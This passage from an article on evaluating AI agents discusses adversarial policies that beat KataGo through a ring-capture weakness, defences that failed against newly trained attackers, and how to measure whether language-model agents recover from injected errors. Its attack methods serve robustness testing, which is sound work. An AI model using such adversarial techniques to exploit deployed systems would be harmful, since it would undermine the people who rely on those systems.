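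The correction works only if the search also tests starts it predicts are safe. In the example above, 500 tests without a failure on the other starts are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% there, more than ten times the overall estimate. The method also assumes that weaker versions fail in roughly the same ways as the final agent, so it could miss a new kind of failure that appears late in training.

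The same approach would work for chess endings. A researcher could run Leela's raw policy on every position, since this takes little compute, and then run the slower search mainly on positions where the raw policy chose a wrong move or gave the right move a low probability. Search sometimes replaces a correct move with a wrong one, so the sample to be searched would also have to include positions where the raw policy was right.

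### Opponents trained to find a weakness

Training an opponent against a game-playing agent can reveal the agent's fatal errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker wins almost every game against KataGo, but amateurs can beat the attacker. Its best-known method leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo misjudges the danger to them until the attacker captures them. Human experts can also beat KataGo with this method.

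An attack like this measures something different from ordinary strength. In the card game study, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, two agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points when a learning opponent trained to beat each one. Each agent faced only one such training run, so part of the difference could be luck.

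*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first was extra training, introduced by KataGo's developer, in which a small share of self-play games start from positions with the ring pattern. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows the share of games each defended program lost. More search visits make the program stronger.

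| Defence | Against known attacks | Against an attacker trained on the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Every defence worked well against known attacks but failed against new ones. After KataGo's developer added further attack positions to its training in early 2024, a new attacker still won 56% of its games against the updated program at 65,536 visits. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, all of which people find about equally easy to answer.

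The defences did make attacks require more computing power or succeed less reliably. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the program from the nine-round defence when that program used 512 search visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. A report of an attack should therefore include the target program's search budget and the computing power the attacker needed.

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. During the nine rounds, some versions of the defended program seemed to resist their attackers. The final attacker then beat all of them, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. The 3/n rule has no equivalent for failed attacks, because an attacker's games are not a random sample of all possible attacks.

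Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They played 720 games against the existing attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attacker succeeded 70% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. However, they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, a test that every defence in the table failed.

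Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because the transformer version of KataGo was vulnerable too. In self-play, a program only meets an opponent with the same blind spots. But the networks that Ju and colleagues tested had learned by imitating a million human games, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games. Large rings may be too rare in either kind of training for a network to learn to judge them.

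KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a privately tuned network that is probably at least as strong as the official ones in normal games but may lag behind them in fixes for known blind spots. Ordinary match results wouldn't reveal that difference. Training a new attacker for every network would, but it takes a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) proposes a method that needs less, called MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for game situations that an agent handles badly.

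### Agents without a solver

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose a series of actions, such as running a command or editing a file, to complete a task. Most such tasks have no solver, so even if there is a reliable test of the finished work, there is no way to determine the guaranteed result halfway through. Many different actions may also be equally good, so counting how often the agent agrees with a reference solution has the same weakness as counting how often a Go program agrees with a human expert.

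Per-step accuracy predicts success on the whole task only under strong assumptions. If every error ruins the task and errors are independent, an agent that is right at 99% of steps completes a 100-step task 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the time. At 99.9% accuracy it succeeds about 90% of the time, so under these assumptions a small gain per step makes a large difference on long tasks.

If the agent can undo some of its errors, its failure rate also depends on how many it can't undo. In this hypothetical comparison, the more accurate agent fails more often because more of its errors are permanent.

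| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with an error | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors that can't be undone | 2% | 50% |
| Chance of completing 100 steps | 96% | 78% |

Repairing errors matters more in longer tasks. Suppose an agent breaks something on 1% of steps and, while anything is broken, has a 20% chance per step of noticing and repairing it. The probability that nothing is broken at the end is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, whether the task takes 100 steps or 1,000. Without repairs, it is 37% after 100 steps and less than one in 20,000 after 1,000.

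The same definition of a fatal error covers these cases. An error that the agent can still repair is harmless because it does not change the guaranteed result. Deleting the only copy of a file is fatal if the task requires that file. A repairable error becomes fatal once too little time or money remains to fix it, just as an idle move with the queen eventually turns a win into a draw. As in the attacker-defender game, though, the agent's chance of recovering also matters, because the agent may never notice an error it could have repaired.

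The experiment by Brausen and colleagues suggests a way to measure that chance. A researcher could stop an agent partway through a task, replace its next action with a wrong one, and let it continue. A drop in the success rate from 80% to 78% would mean the agent can usually recover from that kind of error, while a drop to 10% would mean it usually can't. The test should run in a copy of the working environment, so that a permanent error does no real damage. Repeating it with different kinds of error would show which ones the agent can recover from.

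The same method can grade the agent's own actions. The researcher saves the state before and after an action, runs the agent to the end of the game many times from each, and compares the success rates. Detecting a drop of 10 percentage points with 80% reliability can take about 400 runs from each state, so a researcher would have to reserve the method for the few actions that seem most likely to have decided the outcome.
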